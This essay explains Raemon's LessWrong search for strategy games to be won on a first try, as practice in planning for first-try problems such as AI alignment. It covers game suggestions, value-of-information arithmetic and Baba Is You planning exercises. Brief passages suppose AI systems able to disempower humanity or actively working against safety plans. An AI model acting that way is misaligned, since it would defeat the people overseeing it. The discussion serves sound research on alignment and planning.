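# One-shot strategy games as practice for problems that allow only one try

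## Why practise for problems that allow only one try

One-shot play means trying to win a game on the first playthrough. In a post titled *One-shot strategy games?* on 11 March 2024, Raemon asked readers of LessWrong, a web forum about human reasoning and the risks of AI, for computer strategy games that a newcomer could plausibly beat on the first attempt, but only by trying very hard. Raemon, a moderator and team member at LessWrong, was assembling a set of very different exercises to train and test people's general reasoning on open-ended problems. Strategy games would cover one part of the set. A player who has to manage scarce resources and decide how much to find out before committing faces some of the difficulties of planning a long and ambitious project.

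For the exercise, only the first run of a game counts. The request does not ask for games that can be played only once, and players normally return to most of the suggested games many times. It also does not mention AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. The link to alignment comes from Raemon's earlier essay *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), which sets out the training approach behind the request, and from exercises that Raemon built later.

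### Problems without a second attempt

In a first-try problem the first serious attempt must succeed, because nobody can undo a failure or try again. Such a problem may contain many smaller ones that do allow retries. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of a shoe company. Its founders can redesign the shoe as often as they like, but they usually get only one try at the company, because eventually the funders run out of money or the key employees lose hope. Testing helps, but the real attempt must still succeed the first time. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it should have entered orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightless flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. No test chamber on Earth would have reproduced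 those eleven months exactly.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks alignment is this kind of problem, because people can safely experiment only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and what they learn has to hold for the first systems that are strong enough. In a 2022 list of the difficulties on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky did not claim that any of them was impossible for human science to solve, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. So much of Yudkowsky's pessimism comes from the shortage of time and tries.

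The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, places the decisive attempt at the first moment when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. From then on, people depend on the systems choosing not to do so, rather than being unable to. Carlsmith also points out that having a single try need not be frightening. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water makes a first critical try with respect to poison, and the moon landing went right the first time because people had worked on similar enough problems at lower stakes. The worry therefore also requires that failure is reasonably likely and that safe work beforehand does not teach enough. People dispute both premises for alignment. Games would not settle either dispute or change the AI systems, but they aim to improve the person who has to plan the attempt.

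### Inventing better feedback

Raemon's case for such training rests on a general claim about feedback loops, the cycles of acting, seeing the result and adjusting. *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* argues that hard fields are hard because their feedback loops are bad, and counts research on existential risk among the worst cases. A commenter on the essay distinguished loops that are slow, noisy or poor in information. An archer sees within a second or two where the arrow went. High-frequency traders also get quick results, but very noisy ones. A forecaster may wait months or years for a result that has fairly little noise but also little information. On the first-try view, alignment researchers are worse off than the forecaster, because the result they care about most would arrive too late for anyone to use.

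Raemon then predicts that people can learn to think better even about fields like these if they learn to invent feedback loops and then do a great deal of deliberate practice. Deliberate practice means repeated work on tasks at the edge of one's ability, with clear results and reflection on them. Raemon calls the prediction bold, and the essay's support for it is mostly personal. After twelve years that included puzzle-solving exercises and a demanding job, Raemon felt better at thinking, but not "overwhelmingly obviously" better. Raemon also cites a remark by Romeo Stevens, another commenter, that people who practise with a correct picture of how a skill works often improve astonishingly quickly. If someone practises and does not improve, the picture is probably wrong. When the essay appeared, Raemon had tried the approach for a couple of weeks and wrote that it was too early to tell whether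 it worked.

What should people practise on, then? Existing rationality training, in Raemon's view, offered either quick and reliable feedback on things that only loosely track what matters, or very slow feedback in which luck often swamps skill. Raemon therefore treats the loop itself as the main product of training, ahead of any right answer. The method has five elements:

1. Do hard thinking exercises in a variety of fields, at the edge of one's ability, where it is obvious how well one did.
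2. After learning the answer, work out what one could have done better, and draw as much general insight from the exercise as possible.
3. Find or design better exercises, closer to one's real goals but still with a result that one can check.
4. Look for the places in one's job or main project where poor reasoning holds the work back, and find ways to reflect on those slower and vaguer problems too.
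5. Also try things that seem vaguely helpful, even if one cannot explain why.

Raemon thought that some earlier training had relied too much on hunches of that last kind, but still wanted some room for them.

The first exercise came from *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that require little formal mathematics or physics. Raemon ran three nested loops. In the innermost, the solver works on a puzzle until 95% confident of the answer, checks it, reflects on how they could have solved it better, and chooses the next puzzle partly for how much it is likely to teach. The grade depends mostly on learning something new about how to think, and a little on getting the answer right. In the middle loop, which is slower, the solver checks whether they are getting better at *Thinking Physics* puzzles. In the outermost, they check whether their day job is going better and consider which other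 exercises would help most with the vague problems that come up there.

With its 95% target, the exercise trains calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen, as well as physical reasoning. Solvers can take as long as they want, so they have no excuse for guessing. Someone who honestly reaches the target should be wrong about once in twenty puzzles. A solver who is wrong five times in twenty can see from the score that they have been stopping too early.

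Raemon chose these puzzles because they were at hand, and expected to replace them. Solving them was closer to the real goal than memorising a list of cognitive biases, but still many steps from Raemon's job, which was to design forum software that might help with intellectual progress or existential risk. Two older organisations, the Center for Applied Rationality and Leverage Research, had by Raemon's account started with a large, vague aim, such as training formidable and clear-thinking people, and worked backwards to something concrete enough to work on. Raemon had learned many techniques from both but found the results unsatisfying, and so started with something concrete instead.

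Trial workshops changed that plan. Participants were willing to give the idea a few days but not months, and it seemed useful to ask them, after some physics puzzles, how the work connected with their jobs, which skills they wished they had there, and what exercise would build those skills. Raemon came to think that training works best when it starts from a concrete end and a vaguer end at once, with a graded series of exercises joining them. The description of Raemon's series of posts on the subject, also titled *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, gives a physics puzzle that takes a couple of hours as an example of the concrete end. Its example of the vaguer end is learning to make calibrated "cruxy" predictions about one's own plans, meaning forecasts whose outcome would change what one does.

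### Where a first playthrough fits

Raemon ultimately wanted to train research taste in unfamiliar fields, with AI alignment as the motivating case. Raemon observed that in 2023 the most respected alignment researchers still disagreed about which parts of the problem would be hard, what counted as progress, and often what good thinking about it looked like. They also disagreed about how much one can learn from quick experiments on current AI systems if what matters is a future event that people must get right on the first try. Nobody can rehearse that event, but a first playthrough of a strategy game offers roughly the chance to practise planning for something unfamiliar.

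Ordinary play of strategy games gives excellent feedback but much less practice in foresight than one-shot play. A master's student who commented on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* compared the feedback in strategy games and AI research. A match takes an hour or two, while a single experiment takes at least a day to give a result, and the game's feedback is also less noisy and more detailed. But players usually use that feedback by losing, noticing why, and starting again, which makes them better at that game without requiring much foresight.

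When only the first run counts, the player still finds out within hours whether the plan worked, but cannot use a defeat to improve a second run. Any improvement has to come earlier, from reading the rules closely, listing what could go wrong, or deciding which unknowns are worth spending a turn to investigate. In the discussion under *One-shot strategy games?*, Raemon gave the example of stopping for an extra fifteen minutes to think about how the long game might play out and what dangers one has not yet considered. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much better the player does afterwards, and a player who keeps facing this choice in new games has some chance of learning to judge it.

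Players can therefore try again, but with a different game each time. This explains why Raemon cared so much about variety. When many readers suggested roguelikes, which generate a new world for each run and make death permanent, Raemon answered that part of the point was to apply the same skills to radically different setups. The exercise also requires many games, since each person can use a game only once. It fails if lessons from one game do not carry over to the next, let alone to research.

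A comment on the 2023 essay had already raised the idea of one-shot exercises and explicitly linked it to alignment. The commenter described alignment as designing, in one shot, a system that holds up under roughly superhuman optimisation pressure, meaning pressure from something that finds weak points better than people can. Physics puzzles have no such adversary, but people face one when they write a tax code or design a cryptocurrency, a JavaScript engine without security holes, or a set of *Magic: The Gathering* cards with no combination strong enough to ruin the game. Practising on any of these would be far too expensive, so the commenter proposed the reverse task of building something, optionally in one shot, that could compete with solutions other people had already optimised. One example was a gravity-powered machine that throws an eight-pound pumpkin as far as possible on a budget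 of $5,000.

Raemon doubted that tax codes and the like would work as exercises, since they take a long time to learn and allow perhaps one attempt a year, but agreed that adversarial pressure was worth looking for. Single-player strategy games supply little of it, because their designers set the obstacles in advance rather than in response to the flaws in a particular player's plan.

### The objection from early science

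One reader of *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* thought that feedback was the wrong place to start, at least for alignment. The reader said a feedback loop needs a goal, a way to check whether you have reached it, and a way to get closer. Engineers usually have all three, but scientists in a new field often lack the goal, because their main difficulty is finding the right question. Darwin boarded the *Beagle* assuming, as nearly all naturalists did, that species had separate origins and never changed. It is hard to see what feedback could have led him to the idea that species change when he was not considering it. The puzzles in *Thinking Physics* seemed no help with this, since someone else has already formulated the question.

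The reader also thought the demand for clear feedback does harm. People who found a field may have to stay confused for years, in ways they cannot yet explain to colleagues or funders. If they feel obliged to show measurable progress, they will pretend things are clearer than they are, leave for a clearer subject, or adopt the nearest formal concept in place of what confused them and move on. The reader thought alignment was especially vulnerable to this because its researchers had no precise, agreed meaning for basic terms such as agency, optimisation and deception. A second commenter broadly agreed, and thought the focus on feedback was closer to what had gone wrong in alignment research than to what the field had lacked. But the same commenter offered Michael Faraday as a counterexample, because he worked with excellent feedback loops and still had a superb sense of which question to ask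 next.

Raemon replied that the essay was mainly about how to train people for vague, early-stage science, not how to conduct research, and that nobody should pick a research direction for its good feedback. Raemon thought the harm was already happening without puzzle exercises. Researchers were drifting towards machine-learning experiments because clear results make it easier to show that their work is real, and they were leaving the harder problems alone. The main alternative was to pick a direction, explore it for months or years, and hope to have good research taste. Raemon would have supported many people in doing that if nothing better existed, but thought it a sad position. Raemon also repeated that puzzles like those in *Thinking Physics* were inadequate, and said the project would count as failing if six months of work had not produced much better exercises.

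This reply answers the charge of harm fairly well. Someone can spend Saturday on puzzles and Monday on a question that has no clear form yet, and the puzzles impose no deadline on the question. The reply answers the point about Darwin less well. Raemon expected that exercises for vaguer skills would be fairly straightforward to design, but gave no example of one in which the solver has to come up with the question. One-shot games partly require this, since a newcomer has to discover which quantities matter and which dangers exist, but the designer has already decided what counts as winning. The first reader's account of Darwin still leaves some room for training. Darwin used to predict what rock formations would be like before he reached them, and the reader accepted that this practice may have helped him notice small differences that other people missed.

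## Which games can test a first attempt

In *One-shot strategy games?*, Raemon wanted games that combine strategy, resource management, hidden information and a recurring choice between exploring (finding out more) and exploiting (using what one already knows). A newcomer should be able to win, or at least reach a clear milestone, within 30 to 120 minutes on the first play, but even a good player should fail unless they try very hard. Raemon did not expect any reader to have managed this. It only had to seem plausible for someone who paused a lot and thought for a long time about each turn.

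Few games meet all these requirements. One commenter, a methodical player, needs two to five times as long as a typical player in some genres, so a game that normally lasts an hour can take an afternoon when someone plays it as Raemon intended. Many games have a hard mode that would suit the exercise, but players must first win on an easier setting to unlock it, and by then they have used up their first playthrough. Copying someone else's save file might avoid this. Popular games are also less useful than obscure ones, because more participants have already played them.

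### What readers suggested

Several readers proposed *Slay the Spire*, in which the player fights a series of battles with a deck of cards and adds new cards between them. *Luck Be a Landlord*, which someone had already given Raemon as an example, is similar, but the player adds symbols to a slot machine and has to earn enough coins to pay a rising rent. *Into the Breach* is a game of small tactical battles where the player sees each enemy attack coming and can move things around so that it misses or hits another enemy. The player can adjust the game's length by choosing how many islands to fight over. All three games reward planning with limited means but give the player very little to investigate.

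*Brogue* is much better on that point. The player goes down through a dungeon to fetch an amulet and has to get out alive, and nearly everything they pick up is unidentified. They know a potion only by its colour, which changes from game to game, and a scroll only by a string of gibberish. The game gives percentages for what each item might be. A player in trouble can gamble on an unknown potion, use one of the scrolls or potions that identify other items, or look for another way out. The reader who recommended *Brogue* had never heard of anyone winning it on the first try, and needed about three and a half hours for a first victory, so it probably fails the conditions on both difficulty and time.

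In *Slipways*, a game about settling planets and linking them by trade, exploring with probes uses time and money that the player could spend on settlements. Surviving to the end is easy, so the person who recommended the game suggested counting only a five-star score on the "Tough" setting as a win. In the board game *Stratego*, the opponent's pieces are hidden, and players can set a computer opponent's strength and limit the time per turn.

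Two other suggested games would need a target set from outside the game. *Mount & Blade II: Bannerlord* is a large medieval simulation with systems including trading, crafting, quests and tournaments, and a reader proposed trying to earn a certain amount of gold in an hour. The player would have to choose between exploring a new system and exploiting one they already know how to profit from. But the reader did not know whether the target should be ten thousand or a hundred thousand, and the game's real-time battles also test reflexes. *Universal Paperclips*, a game about running a paperclip business, has clear stages that could serve as milestones, but a player who does badly only progresses more slowly and cannot lose. The person who suggested it withdrew the suggestion after replaying it, because new options appear constantly and the player cannot tell how much each one helps.

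One proposal avoids the need to tune a game's difficulty by having two participants play each other. However hard the game is, one of them will usually win, so about half the participants succeed. They write the names of twenty games from the website Board Game Arena on cards, remove any that either of them recognises, and draw one at random. They start the chess clock before reading the rules, so every extra minute spent on the rulebook leaves one less minute for play. A human opponent also supplies some of the adversarial pressure that single-player games lack. But a win shows only that one player did better than the other, and both may have played badly.

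Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play each other at unfamiliar variants of noughts and crosses, with one round of each variant per person. They then compared the moves with three computer models. One looked a single move ahead, another looked about five moves ahead and judged positions in a more sophisticated way, and the third moved at random. The one-move model predicted people's choices best overall, and accounted for most of the moves of 243 players. This suggests that people don't think hard by default in a new game, which leaves room for an exercise that calls for it, though it doesn't show that these people would have won more often by looking further ahead.

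### Betting without scouting

One reader advised against *Slay the Spire*, though it fitted the other conditions well, because the player can nearly always see what an enemy will do next turn, so in practice the game hides very little. Someone else objected that a card's value often depends on later cards and bosses that the player doesn't yet know. The reply was that no action in the game reveals a future fight or reward before it arrives, so the player can only bet on what is coming.

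The dispute depends on the difference between randomness and hidden information. A die roll is random, and the rules set the probability of each outcome. Hidden information is a fact that affects the game but the player cannot see directly, such as a card in an opponent's hand. A commenter offered a rule of thumb. If you can learn about the same fact more than once, it is hidden information. For example, an opponent's card influences how they play, so you can learn a little about it from each move. If a fact goes from completely unknown to completely known in one step, you can treat it as randomness. A shuffled deck is usually random by this rule, but if players can peek at the top card, the order of the deck becomes hidden information that may be worth spending resources to learn.

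*Slay the Spire* is almost entirely random by this test, except for a flaw in its random number generators. *Correlated Randomness in Slay the Spire*, a blog post linked in the discussion, explains that the generators all start from the same value, so an early result can reveal a later one. For instance, if the first card reward offered after the first fight is uncommon, a potion will also drop, unless the player was given potions at the start. Players who know about the flaw can use it to scout, but newcomers don't know about it.

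Betting well is still a useful skill. In *Analysis of Uncertainty in Procedural Maps in Slay the Spire*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2025) measured the entropy, or unpredictability, of players' routes through the map in 20,000 runs. Winning runs tended to have higher entropy. Perhaps good players take more risks, or perhaps risks are safer to take when a run is going well. Either way, the game gives players practice at choosing between gambles, but a planner also needs to practise deciding whether to gamble now or wait.

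Even in *Slay the Spire*, a newcomer can scout the rules. In poker, an opponent's hand is hidden state, while whether a straight beats a flush is a rule that a beginner may not know. Anyone who knows the rules can work out exactly which hidden states are possible, but unknown rules could be almost anything, and guessing them depends heavily on experience with similar games. Raemon had meant something wider still, including whether it is worth stopping to think for longer, and conceded that the original wording was loose. *Slay the Spire* is fine for that wider purpose, but *Brogue* or *Slipways* is a better choice for practice at giving up resources to learn a fact.

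The calculation behind such a payment is short. Vaniver, a LessWrong user, defines value of information as how much answering a question lets a decision-maker improve the decision. Suppose a player has to settle at one of two sites and cannot move afterwards. The known site yields 5 coins a turn. The unknown site yields 10 a turn with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so settling there blind is worth 4 a turn on average, and a player who cannot scout should take the known site. Scouting costs one turn and reveals which kind of site it is. The player then gets 10 a turn with probability 0.4 and falls back on 5 with probability 0.6, which averages 7. With *n* turns left, the comparison is

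$$7(n-1) > 5n, \quad \text{so} \quad n > 3.5.$$

Scouting is therefore worthwhile when at least four turns remain. With four turns left, it brings an average of 21 coins, compared with 20 without scouting. With three left, it brings 14 compared with 15, and with ten left, 63 compared with 50. The information adds 2 coins for every remaining turn, before subtracting the 7 coins that the turn spent scouting would have brought. If the unknown site could never yield more than 4, scouting would be worth nothing however long the game, because nothing the player learned would change their choice.

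It matters that the choice is final, because a player who could move freely would do better to settle at the unknown site for a turn. They would learn the same thing and earn 4 coins on average. In practice, most of the difficulty is that a first-time player also has to guess the numbers, including how many turns remain, and no formula removes the need to guess.

### Experience and luck

One commenter doubted that any game could meet Raemon's conditions. Modern strategy games are hard largely because the designers expect people to lose, learn what works and try again, which is much of the fun. On a first play with a strict time limit, the result would depend on luck and on what the player remembers from other games. Nobody can "try harder" to guess what the designers decided about obstacles that have not appeared yet. The commenter had a friend who was uncannily good at picking strong strategies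 in unfamiliar games, and who had built up this intuition by playing an inordinate amount.

Another suggestion, *Farm Keeper*, shows how severe this problem can be. The player lays out tiles to earn money and cannot move them later, but new kinds of tile appear during the game and change which layout is best. A player who carefully optimises for the tiles seen so far may end up worse off for it. The reader who mentioned the game thought it might conceivably teach flexibility, but called it somewhat unfair as a one-shot exercise.

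Designers can remove most of the advantage of genre experience by building games for the purpose. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small turn-based games made to compare AI systems with people. The games come without instructions or a stated goal, contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and avoid resemblance to existing games. Ten members of the public tried each game once, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. It scores players by the number of actions they take on first contact, including those spent working out the rules. Comparing the best first playthrough with the shortest known solution shows roughly how many actions went into exploration. This design answers the objection about experience quite well, but the games are meant to be easy for people, the median attempt took 7.4 minutes, and players could restart a level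 whenever they liked. Nobody has yet made the long, difficult version that Raemon's request would need.

The objection about luck is more fundamental, because it follows from the conditions themselves. Raemon wanted games in which information is valuable but gathering all of it is not always right. In any such game, players can skip some information and gamble at reasonable odds, so some will win by guessing. One playthrough is therefore a poor measure of how well someone played.

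*Ludometrics* (2018) treats luck and skill as separate quantities, so a game can have a lot of both, like poker, or little of either, like noughts and crosses. Chess has much skill and little luck, and slot machines have the reverse. Even in poker, though, the result of a single hand is close to arbitrary. The sequel to *Slay the Spire* also has a lot of both luck and skill. *AlphaDefect* (2026), which describes an AI system that plays the game, reports that players who uploaded their runs to a website won between 10.9% and 13.4% of runs with three of the characters. Yet on an earlier version of the game, at a high difficulty setting, between 0.9% and 5.1% of people with at least 20 uploaded runs had won at least 80% of them, depending on the character. Luck would almost never produce a record like that, so most runs are probably winnable by someone who plays well enough. But it took many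 runs to show this, and they were not first attempts.

The result of one game is weak evidence of whether a player is careful. Suppose, for example, that half of all participants are careful, and that careful players win 40% of their first plays while other players win 20%. Someone who wins then has a two-in-three chance of being careful, and someone who loses still has a three-in-seven chance. Evidence builds up slowly over further games, because each win doubles the odds that the player is careful but each loss multiplies them by three quarters. After 22 different games, a typical careful player would have about nine wins and thirteen losses, which would raise the odds by a factor of about twelve. At an hour or two per game, testing one person this way would take several full days of play.

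Organisers can reduce the luck somewhat by giving everyone roughly the same run. In *Slay the Spire*, they can do this by choosing the seed, the number from which the game generates its random events. The game uses separate generators for most of these events, so a longer first fight need not change every later reward, but players who take different paths will still meet different events. Even so, first plays look more useful as practice than as a test, and players need more feedback than a win or a loss to learn from them.

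### Forecasting every turn

In August 2024 Raemon published a much simpler exercise than an earlier one built on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The earlier exercise usually took at least an hour before people found out whether they were doing it right. In the new one, the player picks an unfamiliar turn-based game and spends five minutes each turn writing down as many predictions as possible about how the game works and what new rules or considerations may appear. The player then takes one minute to choose a move. Players should try at least a little to win, but winning is no longer the main goal.

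Raemon recommends recording the predictions in Fatebook, an online tool where the user enters a statement and a probability and later gets an email reminder to check what happened. Grading the predictions trains calibration, as the 95% target did with the physics puzzles. Some predictions resolve on the next turn and others only near the end of the game.

After four or five turns the player adds a second step. They think of two or three moves that exclude each other, decide which looks best, and look for a prediction that would change their mind, rather than one that is merely easy to check. They might predict that a particular resource will run short in a few turns, or that by the end of the game they will think some intermediate goal was the right one to pursue now. Raemon gives an example from outside games in *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions* (2024). Before a workshop, a colleague predicted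 whether participants would still be using its techniques six months later. Raemon asked whether people would pay enough to support more workshops, because the answer would decide whether to continue, and so made willingness to pay the most important question on the feedback form.

After two or three rounds of this, the player sets a timer for seven minutes and asks what they are trying to get out of the exercise and how they could do it better. Then they play on and see whether anything has changed.

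For the new exercise, Raemon still wanted short games with fairly deep strategy, but no longer required that a win be barely possible or that people finish. The game should have little or no tutorial, since a tutorial gives away what the player is supposed to predict. It should also hold back information that a newcomer can reasonably guess, because a game that presents everything at the start mostly tests whether someone will read all the menus. So the important unknowns are now mostly the rules, which the debate over *Slay the Spire* had left marginal to the original request.

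Making predictions every turn removes much of the problem of luck. Someone who makes five predictions a turn for twenty turns has a hundred results to learn from instead of a single win or loss. These results are not independent, because one misunderstanding of the rules can spoil many predictions, and good calibration does not guarantee good moves. Experience with the genre still helps, and another commenter suspected that players were mainly learning to guess what designers tend to do.

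Raemon recommends *Luck Be a Landlord* to people who are new to games or to forecasting because it is very simple. They can make a prediction for every button they press until they work out what counts as a turn. Nearly everything is measured in coins, so players can easily compare their options. Raemon's harder recommendation is *The Battle of Polytopia*, a game of exploration and conquest in which players have to work out what the common measure should be. Raemon suggests cancelling the tutorial and starting a new game against three opponents on the hard setting. *Into the Breach* comes third because it becomes predictable sooner.

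*Luck Be a Landlord* seemed less promising at first. At a four-day workshop for nine people earlier in 2024, Raemon had participants roughly estimate numbers relevant to their choices in the game, such as how many coins a card would bring by default and how likely they were to find others that combined well with it. In the *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report* (2024), Raemon wrote that the simplest improvement would be to drop this part, unless there was a better way to build on it. Raemon kept the game in the later exercise but started with predictions, which are easier for beginners than estimates.

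People tend to stop doing the exercise partway through a game. Once they feel that they understand the game, they drift into simply playing it, and Raemon felt the same pull. The suggested remedy is to predict which concepts an expert would use, but Raemon tried to work these out for *Slay the Spire* without success. In a review of the wider habit of prediction, written a year after *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*, Raemon at first thought that it had never become a clearly useful skill. While writing the review, Raemon asked whether anyone would be using a current project in a year, and realised that by default nobody would. Asking the question had plainly helped, but Raemon was less sure that recording the answer in Fatebook added anything.

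## Planning a puzzle without touching it, and what the failures show

Players in the forecasting exercise make a move every few minutes, so they keep finding out where they were wrong. In Raemon's earlier exercise with *Baba Is You*, players must plan a whole level before making a move. *Baba Is You* is a puzzle game in which the player pushes blocks around a grid. Some blocks are words, and a row of words such as "rock is push" sets a rule, so moving the words changes the rules.

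The player can see the entire level from the start. A newcomer has to guess what some things do, but most of the difficulty lies in working out the consequences of what is already on the screen. A commenter contrasted this with *The Witness*, where players have to experiment to discover the secret rule behind each set of puzzles, so a detailed plan would be much less useful. Many *Baba* levels also have one or two apparent solutions that don't work, which makes the game a good test for overconfidence in planning.

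### A complete plan before the first move

The exercise takes two to three hours. Raemon's instructions, *Exercise: Planmaking, Surprise Anticipation, and “Baba is You”*, go roughly as follows:

1. Choose an unfamiliar level, preferably with at least one new kind of object or rule. Raemon's favourite version is for people who have never seen the game and have to guess even what counts as winning.
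2. Study the level without moving. Write down the details that seem relevant, and guess how each unfamiliar thing will behave.
3. Write a complete plan as a series of steps, with one or two backup plans where a step might go more than one way. If you are stuck, set a timer for ten minutes and list at least ten strategies that might help, such as splitting the problem into parts or having a snack.
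4. Give each step a probability of going as expected, and list what else could happen. If one of the surprises seems more likely than the step itself, revise the plan. Then estimate the chance that the whole plan works.
5. Carry it out. If it fails, go back to planning. After three serious attempts you may play freely.
6. Spend ten minutes on what you could have done better, including how you might have reached the key idea sooner.

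The separate estimates in the fourth step are useful because small doubts add up. A plan with five steps, each 90% likely to go as expected regardless of the others, has only a 59% chance of going entirely as expected.

Raemon accepts that planning everything in advance is usually a bad idea, since five minutes of trying something can show that hours of thought went in the wrong direction. The exercise is for problems where experiments are slow or noisy, or where the first attempt has to work. Asking yourself how you expect a plan to turn out often reveals a flaw, and it is quicker than watching the plan fail.

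### Nine failures at 70%

Three junior alignment researchers each did the exercise one-on-one with Raemon, who described the results in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024). Two were new to the game. They solved the first couple of levels, which are close to a tutorial, and then reached a harder one. The third had played before and started near where they had left off.

Each of them looked at the hard level for a while and decided that it was basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true, carried out their plans, and found that it was false. Each then chose a different doubtful assumption, again said about 70%, and failed again. The same thing happened a third time, though one of them lowered a later estimate to 60%.

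Forecasts at 70% should fail three times in ten. If nine of them are well calibrated and independent, the chance that all nine fail is

$$0.3^9 \approx 0.00002,$$

or about twice in 100,000 cases. These forecasts were not really independent, since each person made three about the same level. But they made the second and third after seeing the earlier ones fail, and could have taken that into account. Even if we count only each person's first forecast, all three would fail just 2.7% of the time. So it is fairly safe to say that these people were overconfident about these levels. How bad their plans were is less clear. If each plan had really had a 25% chance of working, nine failures in a row would still happen about 7.5% of the time.

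Raemon's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and got similar results. Some of them were 90% sure of plans that failed. Raemon thought a later group, which mixed younger and more experienced people in AI safety and included several pessimists, did better overall. One of them made a correct plan on the first try, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of success. A third, whom Raemon calls Bob, was about 50% confident in each of three attempts and got them all wrong. That would happen to a well-calibrated person one time in eight, so Bob's estimates may have been fine. But Bob was shaken because the errors came from directions Bob had not thought of, even in a small artificial world with plenty of time to think.

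Readers who tried the exercise at a meetup or at home reported more success. One solved two levels with the first plan they carried out, after discarding many others. They found that estimating a plan's chance of working at 10% pushed them to look for a better one. Another person was stuck on one level despite two rounds of brainstorming. The group then played ordinary levels for half an hour, after which this person and a partner solved a different level with one round of planning. The extra play may have helped, but so may the partner or the change of level. Someone working at home found five possible solutions to one level and gave each a 65% to 90% chance of working, and all five worked.

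People whose attempts went well are probably more likely to write about them, and most of these readers had played the game before. The results also depend heavily on the choice of level. At one of Raemon's workshops, a participant spent two hours on a level they had already failed, then looked up the solution and found it was something they would never have worked out. People often stop playing when they reach an unusually hard level, which may have put the junior researcher who started near an old stopping point at a disadvantage. No control group planned the same levels without writing down probabilities, so the results show how some people planned but not whether the exercise improved their plans.

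### A puzzle with a guaranteed answer

A commenter pointed out that going from "otherwise this is impossible" to "so it is probably true" is valid reasoning in a puzzle game, though it sounds absurd. The level has a solution, and if the assumption is false there is no solution, so the assumption must be true. The players were right that the level had a solution, because designers don't normally publish impossible levels. Their mistake was the premise that no solution existed without the assumption, because they had searched the possibilities much less thoroughly than they thought. In alignment research both premises are open to doubt, since nobody has promised that a workable solution exists with the time and resources available.

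The difference can be large. Suppose a planner thinks that, if a solution exists, there is a 70% chance that a doubtful assumption leads to it and a 30% chance that something they have overlooked does. A puzzle has a solution, so the assumption has a 70% chance of working. If there is an even chance that a problem has no solution, the assumption has only a 35% chance.

This weakens the case for applying the game's results to research, because people who make a reasonable inference in a game may not make the same inference at work. After watching people think about AI risk, the commenter suspected that many of them do, but the exercise cannot show this. It does show people overestimating how well they have searched, which would matter in research too.

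Knowing that a solution exists does not justify 70% either. Another player said that after apparently proving a level impossible, they start trying all kinds of unlikely things, and fewer than one in ten work. A better test would include some levels with no solution. One reader proposed letting people write either a plan or a proof that no plan can work. Someone who kept finding convenient assumptions on the impossible levels would then have no valid argument for those assumptions.

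### Working backwards and forwards

A planner can work forwards from the available moves or backwards from the goal. Raemon recommends starting from the goal more often, because the parts of a *Baba* level that are easiest to move are often red herrings, which give the player more options but not the ones needed to win. Raemon had made similar mistakes in strategy games such as *They Are Billions*, where a player might work steadily towards ten more units of production and then discover that the next stage requires a hundred. Asking early whether the game was likely to suddenly become much harder would have helped. Raemon's first puzzle from *Thinking Physics* went wrong in a different way. Raemon tried several approaches, built models, made estimates and felt productive throughout, but got the wrong answer. A study partner who relied more on thought experiments got it right.

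One commenter objected that the junior researchers had already tried working backwards, and that they would have done better to play around with many possibilities. Raemon thought they had mostly worked forwards in their heads and come up with the assumption only after getting stuck. Either way, the assumption filled a gap in the plan. Other players described similar gaps. One had a detailed plan for the game's final level, with a single step that looked impossible, and spent hours on that step. The eventual solution avoided it. A meetup participant often knew how a plan should begin and end but not how to connect the two, and found it best to scrap such plans.

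Working backwards helps most when only one step is missing, because the positions before and after it both limit what it can be. If two steps in a row are missing, the player doesn't know the position between them, so each step has only one fixed end. A commenter gave this as a reason the advanced levels are so much harder. Research plans usually have far more than two missing steps, so working backwards alone seems unlikely to complete one. Raemon later recommended both starting from the key problems and choosing near-term goals that offer tolerable feedback.

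### Better planning or more tries

The first lesson Raemon drew was about convenient assumptions. Yudkowsky complains that people propose alignment plans that depend on a doubtful assumption, then say they may as well assume it is true because everyone is doomed if it is false. Others persuade themselves that the assumption was reasonable all along. The three junior researchers seemed to do this out loud. Raemon is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions, ask what they would do if those were wrong, and think through everything that has to go right for their work to matter.

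That last list can be discouraging. A commenter compared an alignment plan to a new encryption system, which cryptographers advise people not to design for themselves. If ten things have to be right, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, the system is sound with probability

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8%. An intelligent opponent needs only one weakness. The commenter made up these figures, and the answer depends heavily on them. With a 5% chance of error in each part, the system would be sound 60% of the time. The calculation also treats the errors as independent, although a team that is careful about one part is probably careful about the others. Another commenter thought the presence of an opponent was the important part, and compared building a prison with building a bridge. People inside and outside a prison search for its weak points, while a bridge only has to cope with physical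 laws. So the analogy is strongest for AI systems that would actively work against the plan.

Dmitry Vaintrob found much of the discussion too perfectionist and drew a very different lesson. In *Alignment is not all you need* (2025), Vaintrob wrote that people should avoid having to solve a complex problem in one shot, because this is basically impossible without superhuman help. Vaintrob would give up on scenarios in which nobody learns anything new before the decisive step. In Vaintrob's view, an end-to-end plan for AI safety can even do harm, because it commits people to the few parts of the subject they currently understand. Vaintrob also recalled that children at school chess clubs make a great fuss about not touching the pieces while they think, but strong players in friendly games constantly move them to show each other ideas. Vaintrob considers keeping track of imagined positions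 largely a novice's skill and thinks science advances more through better intuitions and ideas.

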